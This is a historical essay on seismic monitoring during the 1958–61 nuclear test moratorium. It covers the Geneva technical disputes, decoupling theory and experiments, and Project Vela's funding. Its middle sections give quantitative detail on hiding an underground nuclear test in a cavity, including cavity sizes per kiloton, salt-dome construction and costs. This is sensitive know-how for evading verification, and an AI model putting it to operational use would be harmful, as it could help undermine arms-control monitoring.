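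During these exchanges the Soviet estimate of earthquakes larger than a 1 kt explosion fell from 7,400 a year to 3,000. The Soviet formula does not produce the lower figure. It gives a 1 kt explosion a magnitude of 4.2, but 3,000 earthquakes a year would imply about 4.5 by the tenfold rule, so the Soviet scientists must have changed something else, perhaps the scale or the earthquake counts. Brown's report to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone*, describes an even lower Soviet figure, one-fifth of the number the Conference of Experts had accepted. Brown called the presentation extremely dishonest. The Soviet delegation had also offered to leave the 1958 estimates as they were, which he took as a sign that it did not believe its own calculation.

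The scientists agreed on some improvements to the equipment, but on nothing else of substance. Their report had one annex for the agreed recommendations and one each for the American, British and Soviet views.

### Two explanations of the split

Barth found that every scientist's position in these disputes matched his nationality. No Soviet scientist defended the Benioff, for example, and no American criticised it. In 1962 the political commentator Robert Gilpin wrote that the Soviet delegation had tried to discredit the American data with "specious scientific arguments" and, when that became embarrassing, had turned to "contrived technicalities". Soviet diplomats accused the Americans of presenting one-sided material to undermine confidence in the control system.

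Barth is more even-handed. He accepts that Fedorov's team was determined to save the 1958 conclusions, but he finds nothing in the official records to show that its members did not believe their arguments, or at least think them scientifically defensible. He also finds that the American scientists had no instructions to look for disagreement and were sincerely worried by the new data. In his view, the data were uncertain enough to support both readings, and each side chose the one that suited its government's position.

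Brown's telegram supports Gilpin's view with evidence that Barth's records could not contain. Brown says that Soviet scientists privately accepted the theory of concealment in cavities but denied it in the formal sessions. A transcript of those sessions would show only the denial. But Brown was not a neutral witness, since in the same telegram he urged the government to use the disagreement as a public justification for resuming tests.

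The make-up of the Western side weakens the Soviet charge that its scientists were bending the numbers to block a treaty. Bethe strongly favoured a test ban and Latter opposed one, yet neither rejected the new data. Penney's government wanted an agreed report, but Brown still found that the British largely agreed with the Americans on the technical questions. Bethe and the British had every reason to object if the numbers were being bent. The Soviet delegation can't be tested in the same way, because none of its members disagreed with Fedorov in the sessions.

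Barth's explanation seems to fit the dispute over magnitudes better, because Riznichenko raised a real problem and the later Nevada formula fell between the two sides' positions. Gilpin's explanation fits the attempt to exclude all the Hardtack II data because of the type of seismograph used.

After five weeks of argument, the American experts had become less confident. In September the joint table had shown that 90 per cent of events above 5 kt could be identified. Brown now reported that, even under the most generous criteria his colleagues could accept, almost all events equivalent to 5 kt would remain unidentified, as would a large share of those equivalent to some tens of kilotons. He expected several years of research to help, but thought it might well raise as many questions as it answered.

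He also worried about the rock. Preliminary calculations by Bethe and by Soviet scientists suggested that an explosion in another rock, such as granite, or at a greater depth might produce a signal several times weaker than in the Nevada tuff, a soft volcanic rock. In that case a magnitude of 4.4, which the Americans associated with 5 kt, could mean 15 or 20 kt. The rock at the main Soviet test site later turned out to have the opposite effect. An American paper published by the State Department warned that every deep underground nuclear explosion so far had been in Nevada tuff, and that applying the results to other rock could be very misleading. A research plan in the same State Department collection, with its first field installations due by September 1960, still listed the relation between magnitude and yield as something to be determined.

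## Hiding an explosion in an underground cavity

A different rock might weaken an explosion's signal, but American physicists had also worked out how a tester could weaken it deliberately, by setting off the bomb in the middle of a large underground cavity. They called this decoupling. In an ordinary underground test the bomb is tamped, or packed tightly against the rock. According to the theory, a cavity could make the distant signal up to 300 times smaller. Since the signal is roughly proportional to the yield, a fully decoupled 300 kt bomb would look like a tamped explosion of 1 kt. The October data had already lowered estimates of the Geneva system's capability, and full decoupling would raise its limit past a megaton.

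Brown and Bethe had already warned in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, their appendix to the Bethe panel's report, that full containment underground might also be the best way to hide a test. Later in 1958, according to Barth, Teller suggested that scientists at the RAND Corporation study how to conceal an explosion. Albert Latter, whose brother Richard had helped work out the American station count at the Conference of Experts, developed the cavity theory at RAND with three colleagues. RAND published it in March 1959.

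### Why a cavity muffles the signal

A tamped nuclear explosion exerts far more pressure than the surrounding rock can withstand. It melts and crushes the nearest rock and permanently pushes the next layers outward. The greater this permanent movement, the stronger the seismic signal at a distance. At Rainier, instruments 110 m from the bomb showed that the rock had moved outward by 15 cm. If the rock moved equally in all directions, the displaced volume at that radius was about 22,800 cubic metres.

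In a cavity, the same energy heats a large volume of thin gas, which presses on the wall much more gently. If the pressure stays below the rock's elastic limit, the wall moves out slightly, as a spring would, without cracking or flowing. The pressure is

p = (γ − 1) W / V

where W is the energy released, V is the volume of the cavity and γ is a constant that depends on the gas. An elastic wall under this pressure enlarges the cavity by

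ΔV = 3pV / 4μ

where μ is the stiffness of the rock against shearing. Putting the first formula into the second gives

ΔV = 3(γ − 1) W / 4μ

and the volume of the cavity has dropped out. Once a cavity is large enough to keep its wall elastic, a larger one makes the signal no weaker.

A rough calculation shows where the large factors come from. *Particle Motions Near Explosions in Halite* (Murphey, 1960), a report by a Sandia Corporation scientist on explosions in rock salt, used a γ of 1.2 and a stiffness of 100 kilobars. With those values, a bomb of Rainier's yield would enlarge a salt cavity by about 107 cubic metres. Rainier displaced about 210 times that volume. The full RAND formula also corrects for the higher speed of sound in salt than in tuff, which raises the ratio further, and RAND estimated it at 300.

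### How big the hole must be

The pressure in the cavity falls as its volume grows, so a bomb of twice the yield needs twice the volume to keep the pressure the same. The radius therefore grows only with the cube root of the yield, and a cavity for 8 kt is twice as wide as one for 1 kt. Depth also helps because the weight of the rock above compresses the cavity wall, and gas at a pressure below that compression cannot pull cracks open.

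*Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960) gave the RAND requirement as 70,000 cubic metres per kiloton for a cavity about a kilometre down in salt. That volume allowed for the shock wave that bounces off the wall and the steady pressure that follows.

The American government had meanwhile asked for a second opinion. In March 1959, *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* presented the analysis by Berkner's panel to James Killian, the President's science adviser. The panel did not know how much pressure rock could take and tried a cautious limit of 50 atmospheres, which requires a cavity of 150,000 cubic metres per kiloton. The table gives the size of a spherical cavity under each rule.

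| Yield | RAND volume (m³) | RAND radius (m) | Berkner panel volume (m³) | Berkner panel radius (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 70,000 | 26 | 150,000 | 33 |
| 5 kt | 350,000 | 44 | 750,000 | 56 |
| 20 kt | 1,400,000 | 69 | 3,000,000 | 89 |
| 100 kt | 7,000,000 | 119 | 15,000,000 | 153 |

To hide a 5 kt explosion, a tester would need a chamber roughly 90 to 110 m across. The panel thought the best method was to pump water into a salt dome, a large natural column of salt, and dissolve out a cavity. It estimated that a cavity of a million cubic metres, enough for about 7 kt, would cost 4 to 7 million dollars and take six months to a year to make.

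The panel calculated an even larger reduction than RAND had, by a factor of about 700. If this was right, a 3.5-megaton explosion could look like one of 5 kt. The members nevertheless committed themselves only to "a factor of ten or more". A tenfold reduction had already occurred unintentionally in the October 1958 series, when the Evans shot produced a signal ten times weaker than that of Tamalpais, which had roughly the same yield.

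The members were cautious about anything larger because the theory had gaps. Nobody had calculated the surface waves that a cavity explosion would produce. Cracks in the wall might open and let the cavity expand much further, and the members admitted to being "entirely ignorant" of how common such cracks were. The theory also predicted a ground shock about 30 times weaker than the one observed from explosions in the open air, which seemed absurd for a bomb underground. Physicists at the Livermore laboratory later proposed that the shock wave from an air burst sweeps along the ground at about the speed of seismic surface waves, and that the resonance feeds extra energy into them. The panel wanted experiments with chemical explosives, followed by nuclear ones.

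### The argument in Geneva

On 12 June 1959 the American delegation gave the Berkner report to Tsarapkin, who promised to send it to Soviet scientists, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Underground A-Tests*. Formal discussion of the cavity theory began only that autumn, in Technical Working Group II, where Fedorov at first refused to discuss it.

Latter and Bethe presented the theory together, although they disagreed about a test ban. Latter had argued against a ban in a book he wrote with Teller, and Fedorov asked Fisk whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent that. The same suspicion could not apply to Bethe, who wanted a ban and would have gained by finding a mistake in the theory. He had also sat on the panel that listed the theory's weaknesses. His support is strong evidence that the physics was sound, but weaker evidence that anyone could dig the cavity.

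Bethe later recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned" by the theory, which implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Soviet delegates asked why a country serious about a treaty should spend time and money on ways to evade it. Soviet scientists also disputed the calculations. The seismologist Konstantin Gubkin argued that a large cavity had essentially no effect on the signal, and Mikhail Sadovsky suggested that it might even make the signal stronger.

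Richards and Zavales write that after several meetings the Soviet side dropped these objections and accepted the theory as valid, but said there was no proof that it would work in practice. This partly agrees with Brown's report that they had accepted it in private. Their position was fair at the time, because the only experiments anyone could show were small British TNT explosions from that summer, which seemed to support the theory. None of the three delegations could think of a way to defeat the method.

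### Chemical explosions in mines

In the first British trial, according to Subterranea Britannica's *Operation Orpheus*, scientists from the weapons research establishment at Foulness fired a 65 lb charge in a borehole in clay, then hung a 2 lb charge in the resulting hole and fired it. The signal fell by about as much as the theory predicted. Other small shots followed in a 6 ft cavity in a Cornish tunnel.

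For a larger test the British took over Greenside, a lead mine in the Lake District. On 19 December 1959 they fired 3,010 lb of explosive in an egg-shaped chamber 1,700 ft down. They had planned to fire a tamped charge of 1,160 lb half an hour later for comparison, but the first explosion destroyed the firing equipment and blew out the sandbags and timber that sealed the tunnel. In January two miners who had wandered into old workings died from gas. The British did not fire the second charge until 29 April 1960. From the two explosions, the scientists estimated that the chamber had reduced the seismic signal by a factor of 10 to 30.

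That is well below RAND's 300, but the chamber was small for its charge. It had about 59 cubic metres for each tonne of explosive at a depth of 520 m, while the RAND rule required 70 at twice that depth. The figure also may not apply to salt, because the rock was andesite, a hard volcanic rock.

The main American experiment, Project Cowboy, took place in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. Murphey's list of shots runs from 17 December 1959 to 4 March 1960, though Richards and Zavales date the experiment to March 1960. Engineers cut two spherical chambers about 800 ft down, one 12 ft and the other 30 ft across. They fired eight charges in the chambers and nine tamped charges for comparison, ranging from 20 to 1,902 lb of TNT. They pumped most of the air out of the chambers to weaken the shock wave, and deliberately overloaded the smaller chamber to see what happened when the wall went past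 its elastic limit.

Several groups analysed the results. Murphey used instruments inside the mine, within a few hundred feet of the charges. In *Project Cowboy*, Adams and Allen (1960) used surface measurements out to 100 km. In *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*, Livermore scientists relied mainly on instruments 4 to 7 km away. All the figures in the table compare a charge in a salt chamber with a tamped charge in salt.

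| Analysis | Reduction, wall elastic | Reduction, chamber overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Latter | 120 | 30, then about 15 for a larger charge |
| Murphey | 40 to 100 | 15 |
| Adams and Allen | 100 | 20 |
| *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* | 100 | 30 and 10 |

Theory had predicted a factor of 132 for salt against salt, so Cowboy came close. The results for the overloaded chamber surprised the physicists more. The reduction declined gradually, whereas many had supposed that decoupling either worked fully or failed once the wall gave way. A charge of about 1,000 lb in the small chamber exceeded the elastic limit by a factor of about 15, yet its signal was 30 times weaker than that of a tamped charge. The damage was slight enough that the engineers reused the chamber for a charge twice as large.

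Latter concluded from this that a tester could fire 20 kt in a cavity meant for only 1 or 2 kt, of a kind that already existed, and the Geneva system would not even detect it. The cavity would need to be perhaps 60 m across instead of 140 m.

At 20 kt, such a test would be over 20,000 times larger than Cowboy's largest chamber charge, which was less than a ton. Latter argued that a nuclear explosion in a cavity produces a shorter pressure pulse than TNT, too brief for the wall to respond to fully, so the TNT results probably understated the decoupling. Latter, Martinelli and colleagues (1960) calculated in *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions* that an overloaded cavity a kilometre down in salt would decouple at least as well as the overloaded one in Cowboy. Murphey, who was more cautious, concluded that only a nuclear explosion could settle the nuclear decoupling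 factor, because a tamped nuclear bomb starts at a far higher pressure than TNT, and that pressure depends on its yield.

Latter still kept a factor of 300 for the Geneva system because the system's figures came from tamped shots in tuff. To reconcile this with the factor of 120, he assumed that a tamped explosion in salt gave a signal two or three times weaker than one in tuff. In December 1961, after the moratorium, the United States tested the assumption with Gnome, a tamped 3 kt explosion in salt in New Mexico. Its signals were significantly larger than those of Logan, a 5 kt explosion in tuff. If the signal is proportional to yield, salt gave at least 1.7 times as much signal per kiloton as tuff, and the reduction relative to a tamped shot in tuff falls from 300 to about 70 or less. The comparison is rough because waves from New Mexico and Nevada cross different rock, but it removed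 the main reason for thinking that Cowboy supported a factor of 300. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that decoupling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

### Dribble, Salmon and Sterling

The nuclear experiments that the Berkner panel had asked for became Project Dribble, part of Project Vela. The plan was for six explosions, some tamped and some in cavities, but the project stopped for lack of money after exploratory drilling and engineering work. When it resumed in September 1962, the engineers planned a cavity for a shot of 100 tons, a fiftieth of the yield the 1958 experts had aimed to identify. They expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that, and construction of the cavity had not begun. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign of how hard it is to carry out a decoupled explosion, even for a government with no need to hide it.

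The solution was to make the cavity with a nuclear explosion. On 22 October 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission fired Salmon, a tamped explosion of 5.3 kt, 830 m down in the Tatum salt dome in Mississippi. It left a roughly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 m. On 3 December 1966 the Commission fired a second device, Sterling, inside the cavity, with a yield of 0.38 kt. According to the Commission's *Project Sterling. Project manager's report*, this was the first decoupled underground nuclear explosion, and one of its aims was to measure how much decoupling reduced the seismic signal at different frequencies. Sterling took place more than seven years after the Berkner panel's request and three years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

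Seismologists usually put the reduction measured in Sterling at a factor of about 70. This is seven times the factor of 10 that the Berkner panel was willing to promise and about a quarter of RAND's figure of 300, which was for a comparison with tuff. A factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.85, so a 5 kt explosion with a magnitude of 4.5 would drop to about 2.6. Earthquakes are about ten times as common for each unit decrease in magnitude, so about 70 times as many would have the same magnitude as the explosion.

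The Soviet Union later ran a similar pair of explosions. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* (1993) dates them to December 1971 and March 1976 and places both in a salt dome at Azgir, almost a kilometre down. Soviet scientists thus tested what their colleagues had called unproven in 1959.

### Could a country have done it in secret?

The Salmon and Sterling tests confirmed the physics, but they are a poor model for evading a test ban. Salmon, a tamped explosion of 5.3 kt, made the cavity for Sterling, which was 0.38 kt, about a fourteenth as large. A country that made its cavity this way would first have to set off a larger explosion that foreign seismographs could easily record.

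Dissolving salt to make the cavity avoids the preliminary explosion but leaves other traces. A million cubic metres of salt weighs about two million tonnes, and dissolving it makes roughly seven million cubic metres of saturated brine. The tester would need a salt dome near enough to water, and would have to bring in the water and dispose of the brine without attracting attention. An existing salt works would be good cover, and since a cavity can survive an explosion, one might serve for several tests. These two advantages seem to me the strongest reasons to take the threat seriously.

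The Berkner panel estimated a cost of about a million dollars per kiloton, which is cheap for a nuclear weapons programme. Dribble's planned cavity would have cost 32 million dollars per kiloton. Small cavities cost more for their size, and the Dribble engineers were working to scientific standards, but the gap suggests that the panel's early estimate was optimistic.

Gas leaks are another difficulty. At Greenside, the explosion broke through its seals and gas spread into the mine. A similar leak from a nuclear test could have released radioactive gas.

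The larger the yield, the less certain it is that a cavity could have hidden the test. Latter reported in 1960 that construction engineers considered cavities for 100 kt feasible, though the Bethe panel had doubted it even for 50 kt. A cavity for 100 kt would be almost 240 m across, seven times as wide as the one used for the Sterling test. A determined government with a salt industry could plausibly have hidden a test of about one kiloton, and perhaps one of a few kilotons. For tens of kilotons, it would have had to rely on Latter's overloaded cavities, which nobody had tried with a nuclear bomb by 1960.

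A cavity hides an explosion less well from nearby stations. The large reductions apply to slow vibrations, which travel thousands of kilometres. The Berkner panel calculated that its reduction factor of 700 would fall to 350 for a network of stations 170 km apart, which could record vibrations of about ten cycles per second. The first analysis of Sterling suggested that its signal began to weaken at about that frequency, a quarter of the value that simple theory predicted. In 1987, the Livermore paper *Sterling revisited* traced the discrepancy to noise that the original analysis had not properly allowed for, and found almost perfect agreement with the theory. A decoupled explosion therefore keeps more of its high-frequency signal than the first analysis indicated, but only stations close to the explosion, and so inside the suspected country, could record it.

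## What Project Vela paid for, and when

Detecting weak signals required good seismographs and people trained to read them, and both were scarce in 1958. Richards and Zavales estimate that only a few tens of institutions worldwide practised seismology. Seismologists worked mostly with paper records, which rarely left the institution that owned them. A seismograph covered only a narrow range of frequencies, and one sensitive enough for weak signals could not also record strong ones. Oil companies used seismic waves for prospecting, but before 1960 pure seismology in the United States received only about $0.7 million a year in national support.

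### What the Berkner panel asked for

Before it turned to cavities, Berkner's panel produced the fullest plan for improving the Geneva system. It met in Washington on 6 and 7 January 1959, a week after senior officials had discussed the October data. Its twelve members included Bethe, Romney and Tukey, the seismologists Frank Press and Jack Oliver, and Benioff, whose seismograph the Soviet delegation criticised that autumn. They were asked to improve the system with existing technology and without adding manned control posts. They considered thirteen techniques and recommended four: surface waves, larger arrays, unmanned stations and deep boreholes.

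The Geneva design gave each control post ten seismometers in a square three kilometres across, and the panel wanted a hundred in the same square. It expected only a modest gain because seismometers so close together pick up some of the same noise. Because no one knew how quickly noise changes with distance, the panel asked for measurements at spacings of 150 to 1,500 feet, which it thought would take a month.

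The panel also made a more ambitious proposal, to fill the 1,000 km gaps between control posts with unmanned stations 170 km apart, about 35 for each post. This would put instruments close to every event in an earthquake region. A 1 kt explosion that shook the rock as strongly as Rainier would move the ground by at least 50 millionths of a millimetre at nine of these stations on average. That is enough to read the first motion with reasonable certainty, and the 1958 experts had required only five readings. Richards and Zavales write that the panel expected such a network to identify 98 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kt.

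Each station would need a seismometer, a recorder, a clock, a radio transmitter and a power source. This equipment would cost $10,000 to $30,000 per station if mass-produced. The panel suggested limiting the network to the most earthquake-prone regions, perhaps a fifth of the world's land. That would require roughly 1,200 stations, with equipment alone costing $12 million to $36 million. Roads or helicopter pads would cost extra, and a technician would have to visit each station every 30 to 60 days. The panel admitted that someone might occasionally fool the instruments. The most useful stations would have been on Soviet soil, so the United States could not install them without Soviet consent.

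Borehole research did not require such consent. Surface noise fades with depth, so a seismometer deep in a borehole should record the signal more clearly. Researchers were already trying this at several thousand feet, and the panel thought it might make small signals ten times easier to detect if engineers could keep instruments working at that depth. The panel expected firmer results by mid-1959.

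The panel also wanted sample detection networks "without delay", to reveal design and operating problems before anyone relied on a full system. It suggested that inspectors set up seismometers at the site of an unidentified event to listen for aftershocks, which would help show that the event had been an earthquake. It took up the 1958 experts' recommendation to put new instruments in the world's existing seismic stations, and urged that this happen within a year, "even if it must be done unilaterally by the U.S."

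In March 1959 the panel called for modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing stations as soon as possible. It outlined a research budget of about $18 million a year, about 26 times what the country had been spending on pure seismology. It also proposed a further $12 million a year for two years to pay for chemical and nuclear explosions underground.

### From the report to the contracts

The Department of Defense took five and a half months to act on the March report. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the department started the research programme on 2 September 1959 and made the money available to ARPA, the agency it had created in 1958 for advanced research. By then the moratorium was ten months old. ARPA had no laboratories. It issued numbered orders that passed money to the armed services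 or other agencies, which hired contractors. A few weeks after the programme started, ARPA signed Order 102, which paid the Air Force for research on monitoring nuclear tests.

The programme became Project Vela, from a Spanish word that Defense Media Network translates as "watchman". Vela Uniform was the seismic programme for underground explosions. Vela Hotel developed satellites to detect explosions in the atmosphere and in space, and Vela Sierra worked on detecting them from the ground without seismographs. These explosions had been the subject of Technical Working Group I, which met in the summer of 1959. Satellites could not detect a contained underground test, so the argument over earthquakes depended on Vela Uniform.

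Vela Uniform was a $10 million effort in the fiscal year from July 1959 to June 1960, according to Bates (*Vela Uniform*, 1961). In May 1960 Eisenhower announced a major expansion, and by January 1961 the programme was spending at a rate of about $66 million a year. Bates called it the largest earth sciences project then under way in the United States.

If spending continued at that rate until June 1961, the two years together cost $76 million, somewhat more than the $60 million the Berkner panel had outlined for its first two years. The panel's plan called for $30 million in each year, but the government spent a third of that in the first. Only about an eighth of the $76 million was therefore spent in the first twenty months of the moratorium.

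Bates's figure of $66 million is hard to reconcile with later totals. The National Research Council puts the programme's total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, or roughly $20 million a year. Spending $66 million in one year would have used up a third of that total. Bates's figure also covered experimental underground explosions, which required drilling and tunnelling as well as seismographs. Richards and Zavales write that the government appropriated and spent the money the panel had recommended for seismology, but not the money for nuclear explosions, which it postponed because the negotiators could not agree on safeguards. The $66 million probably includes work done later or not at all. The average of $20 million a year is close to the $18 million the panel had asked for, so the research seems to have received about what the panel thought it needed, beginning a year late.

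ARPA's accounts show how the agency divided the money into smaller amounts. DARPA's *AO History*, a ledger kept under the agency's later name, lists Order 140 among the orders from 1960 only as "Project VELA", at $3.32 million. Order 146 provided $24,700 for a panel on seismic research.

Most of the work went through a few organisations. The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the secret detection network, gave ARPA technical help. The Coast and Geodetic Survey, part of the Department of Commerce, was to build a worldwide network of stations. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of the Interior also took part, and ARPA invited proposals from universities and companies at home and abroad. Bates wrote that seismologists still needed a better map of the layers of the Earth's crust, a way to raise signals further above the noise, and better methods of telling earthquakes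 from explosions at great distances. Bates added that on-site inspection had to become much faster and cheaper.

In October 1960, two years into the moratorium, ARPA held a symposium on the project. The eighteen papers in *Project Vela Proceedings of Symposium, October 1960* covered the project's scope, progress and plans, including the layout of the worldwide network and a series of explosions for testing equipment. In a talk printed three months later, Bates gave the programme's goal as a marked improvement in detection and identification within two years. His fuller paper for geophysicists, *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, allowed two to three years. On either schedule, the main results would come in 1963 or later, but the moratorium ended eight months after the talk was printed.

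In *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969), a National Research Council committee under Jack Oliver gave an even later start for Vela Uniform, "about eight years ago", or around 1961. Oliver had sat on the Berkner panel and knew the history, so the committee may have been thinking of when large sums reached the universities.

### The standardized network

Before Vela, observatories' records were hard to compare because their instruments were different and often badly calibrated. To fix this, the Coast and Geodetic Survey planned the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, in which every station would record continuously, in the same format, on photographic paper. A seismologist could then compare the size of a wave in two countries without first working out how each instrument had distorted it.

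The network eventually had about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. That number was within the Berkner panel's range of 100 to 200, but these were single stations rather than arrays, and they were outside international control. The United States could supply them without a treaty. Because they recorded earthquakes as well as explosions, they were useful to scientists who had no interest in a test ban. Richards and Zavales credit the network with important support for the theory of global tectonics, which transformed the earth sciences in the 1960s.

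The number of stations working when the moratorium ended is uncertain. Six recorded the first Soviet underground nuclear explosion on 11 October 1961, as did a station in Sweden. That was forty days after testing resumed, so most of the six were probably already running on 1 September. Others may also have been running but missed the signal. The network was still far from complete. The panel had aimed to re-equip stations within a year, but that deadline passed in early 1960, before the programme had much money.

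Recognising an event also took time, because the photographic paper had to be developed and sent to whoever wanted to compare it with the records of other stations. The network was well suited to collecting the earthquake records seismologists needed to learn what an ordinary earthquake looked like, but less suited to raising an alarm.

### Arrays at Fort Sill and elsewhere

ARPA also decided to build seven small arrays in the United States, following the design the 1958 experts had recommended for control posts. The arrays were meant to detect Soviet tests, but they also gave the Americans their first chance to try out something like a Geneva control post. They partly met the panel's request for sample networks, although seven arrays in the United States could not reproduce the problems of a network spread across the Soviet Union.

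The first array was at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. It was probably the Wichita Mountains Seismological Observatory, the subject of a paper at the October 1960 symposium, since the base lies beside those mountains. It seemed able to detect events down to magnitude 4, which the Americans equated with 1 kt, from more than 2,000 miles (about 3,200 km) away, but it could reliably identify only those equivalent to about 5 kt or more. The result was encouraging because it showed that stations beyond the shadow zone could detect small events. But the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is more than 10,000 km from Oklahoma, so the result does not show that Fort Sill could have detected a 1 kt test there.

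The arrays followed the 1958 design, not the Berkner panel's proposal for a hundred seismometers at each post. ARPA later turned to much larger installations, including the Large Aperture Seismic Array in the mid-1960s. The National Research Council lists the Large Aperture array, the smaller arrays and the standardized network among the large expenses before 1970.

The panel had proposed a network of unmanned stations for the gaps between control posts as an addition to the Geneva system, but neither was built. In late 1962, diplomats returned to the idea of automatic stations on a much smaller scale, discussing a handful of sealed "black boxes" on Soviet territory.

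### Boreholes, the ocean floor and signal processing

By 1962 Vela had shown that placing instruments in deep boreholes could improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five or ten. This confirmed the panel's optimism about the method, but it came three years after the date the panel had given. Part of the delay probably came from the difficulty of keeping a delicate instrument working thousands of feet down, a problem the panel had identified.

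The panel had listed ocean-floor seismometers among its thirteen techniques but not among its four recommendations. They could fill the largest gap in any network on land. By 1962 researchers had shown that the instruments could provide useful data for monitoring.

Signal processing relied more on mathematics and computers than on new seismographs. The Earth and the seismograph both change the shape of a P-wave. If a seismologist can estimate the change, a computer can reverse it and reconstruct something closer to the original pulse. The panel had suggested doing this to read first motions more reliably. Computers could also filter an array's records, keeping the frequencies at which the signal was strongest relative to the noise. By 1962 special filtering had considerably improved the performance of large surface arrays.

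An organisation to do such work on a large scale came too late for the moratorium. According to United ElectroDynamics' *Semi-Annual Technical Summary Report for Data Analysis and Technique Development Center* (1962), the company received its contract for the centre, in Alexandria, Virginia, on 16 October 1961. This was six weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. It was a letter contract, which allowed work to begin before the two sides had settled the full terms. They signed the final version, worth $2.9 million, the following April.

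Research on surface waves started earlier but took years to finish. The Lamont Geological Observatory, whose scientists had supplied the first evidence that these waves could identify earthquakes, did the research for the Air Force with ARPA's money. Its contract number comes shortly before that of an Air Force contract that started in July 1960, so the work probably began at about that time. The final report, *Research Directed Toward the Use of Long and Intermediate Period Seismic Waves* (Alsop, 1964), came in July 1964, five and a half years after the panel had recommended the method and a year after the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

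Vela also had to share its findings with seismologists who had been used to keeping their records to themselves. VESIAC, the programme's information centre at the University of Michigan, collected abstracts on seismic noise, instruments and identification, and published the final edition of the list in 1971 as *A Bibliography of Seismology for Project VELA*. By then funding was shrinking. Oliver's committee had complained in 1969 that a change of emphasis in Vela Uniform was markedly reducing the money for basic research. ARPA's yearly budget for seismology and arrays fell from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975. The programme had paid to train many of the country's seismologists, and the cuts came while a comprehensive test ban was still under discussion.

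### Soviet and British research

The Soviet Union began its own new effort in instruments and research in about 1960, according to Richards and Zavales. Its scientists already had experience with large underground chemical explosions. On 3 March 1960 they fired a single 660-ton charge of TNT in an underground chamber in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan. They told the Americans that its seismic waves were as strong as those of a 5 kt explosion under Rainier conditions, more than seven times the size of the charge.

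Albert Latter refused to accept the claim because the Soviet side had given no details to confirm it. His caution was reasonable, but the claim was probably right. Richards and Zavales would now expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5. The Kirgizia shot was therefore an early sign that the same yield could produce a much stronger signal in Soviet rock than in Nevada tuff. If the two sides had exchanged records, American seismologists might have learned that signals varied between regions before they saw it in their own Gnome explosion of December 1961.

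The United States proposed a joint research programme in February 1960, and Tsarapkin agreed on 19 March. The two sides soon disagreed over the nuclear explosions that the Americans wanted to include, so each country continued mainly with its own work.

British researchers gathered early experimental evidence on cavities with small TNT shots in the summer of 1959 and larger ones at Greenside. The first shots came before ARPA had received its assignment. The British work may have been able to start so soon because it was cheap and narrow. It needed a few charges and a disused mine, whereas Vela had to set up contracts, equip observatories in dozens of countries and develop new instruments before it could collect most of its data.

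The table shows how much of the American programme was in place when the moratorium ended.

| Item | Proposal or plan | State on 1 September 1961 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized network | January–March 1959: modern instruments at 100–200 existing stations | Partly installed; six stations recorded the Soviet test of 11 October | About 125 stations |
| Arrays | January 1959: 100 seismometers per control post; then seven small arrays in the United States | Fort Sill probably running | Large Aperture Seismic Array, mid-1960s |
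| Unmanned stations | January 1959: 170 km apart in earthquake regions | None | No network; talks on sealed automatic stations, 1962–63 |
| Deep boreholes | January 1959: firmer results expected by mid-1959 | Still experimental | Gain of five to ten times shown by 1962 |
| Ocean-floor instruments | January 1959: considered, but not among the four recommendations | Still experimental | Useful data by 1962 |
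| Signal processing | January–March 1959: computer analysis of records | No contract for the data centre | Contract on 16 October 1961; filtering gains by 1962 |
| Surface waves | January 1959: recommended for identification | Lamont at work, probably since mid-1960 | Final report in July 1964 |
| Test explosions | March 1959: $12 million a year for two years | Chemical explosions only | Salmon in 1964, Sterling in 1966 |
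| Satellites (Vela Hotel) | 1959: part of ARPA's programme | None in orbit | First pair in 1963, according to DARPA's *Vela* |

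## Why the research needed nuclear explosions

The Berkner panel had wanted nuclear explosions for seismic research, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had promised not to test. ARPA could still buy seismographs and boreholes. In 1960, however, American seismologists had records only from Rainier and the October 1958 shots, all in Nevada tuff. They most needed records of explosions in granite, salt and other rocks, and in cavities, which they could not collect during the moratorium.

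### What TNT could replace

Seismic waves travel through the Earth in the same way whatever produced them. Seismologists can use a chemical charge fired at a known place and time to measure how fast the waves travel through the crust and how quickly they weaken, and to check a station's instruments. A chemical explosion should also produce an upward first motion everywhere, as a nuclear one does. According to the State Department record, Doyle Northrup, a Defense Department scientist, told senior officials in May 1960 that nobody could yet distinguish chemical from nuclear explosions by their seismic signals. Researchers could therefore use TNT to learn a good deal about how explosions differ from earthquakes.

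TNT was less useful for predicting the strength of the seismic signal from a given nuclear yield. A nuclear device releases its energy from a tiny volume at enormous pressure and melts the rock around it. TNT turns into gas at a much lower pressure, so a different share of its energy may go into seismic waves. The only way to measure the difference was to fire both in the same rock.

If the Soviet explosion of 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia really produced seismic waves as strong as those from a 5 kt nuclear shot, either TNT was much more efficient than a nuclear device at making seismic waves, or the rock in Kirgizia was much better than Nevada tuff at producing and carrying them. Nobody could separate the two effects without a nuclear shot in Kirgizia or a large TNT shot in Nevada.

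Chemical charges were also limited by their size. A 5 kt charge would take 5,000 tons of TNT, enough to fill a sphere about 18 m across. A 20 kt charge would take some thirty times as much explosive as the Soviet scientists used in Kirgizia.

### The American plan for nuclear shots

The Berkner report was meant to help the talks along, but it recommended that the United States resume underground nuclear tests "as soon as feasible" to find out how easily a country could cheat, according to the N.Z. Press Association. The Soviet diplomat Tsarapkin received the report in June 1959.

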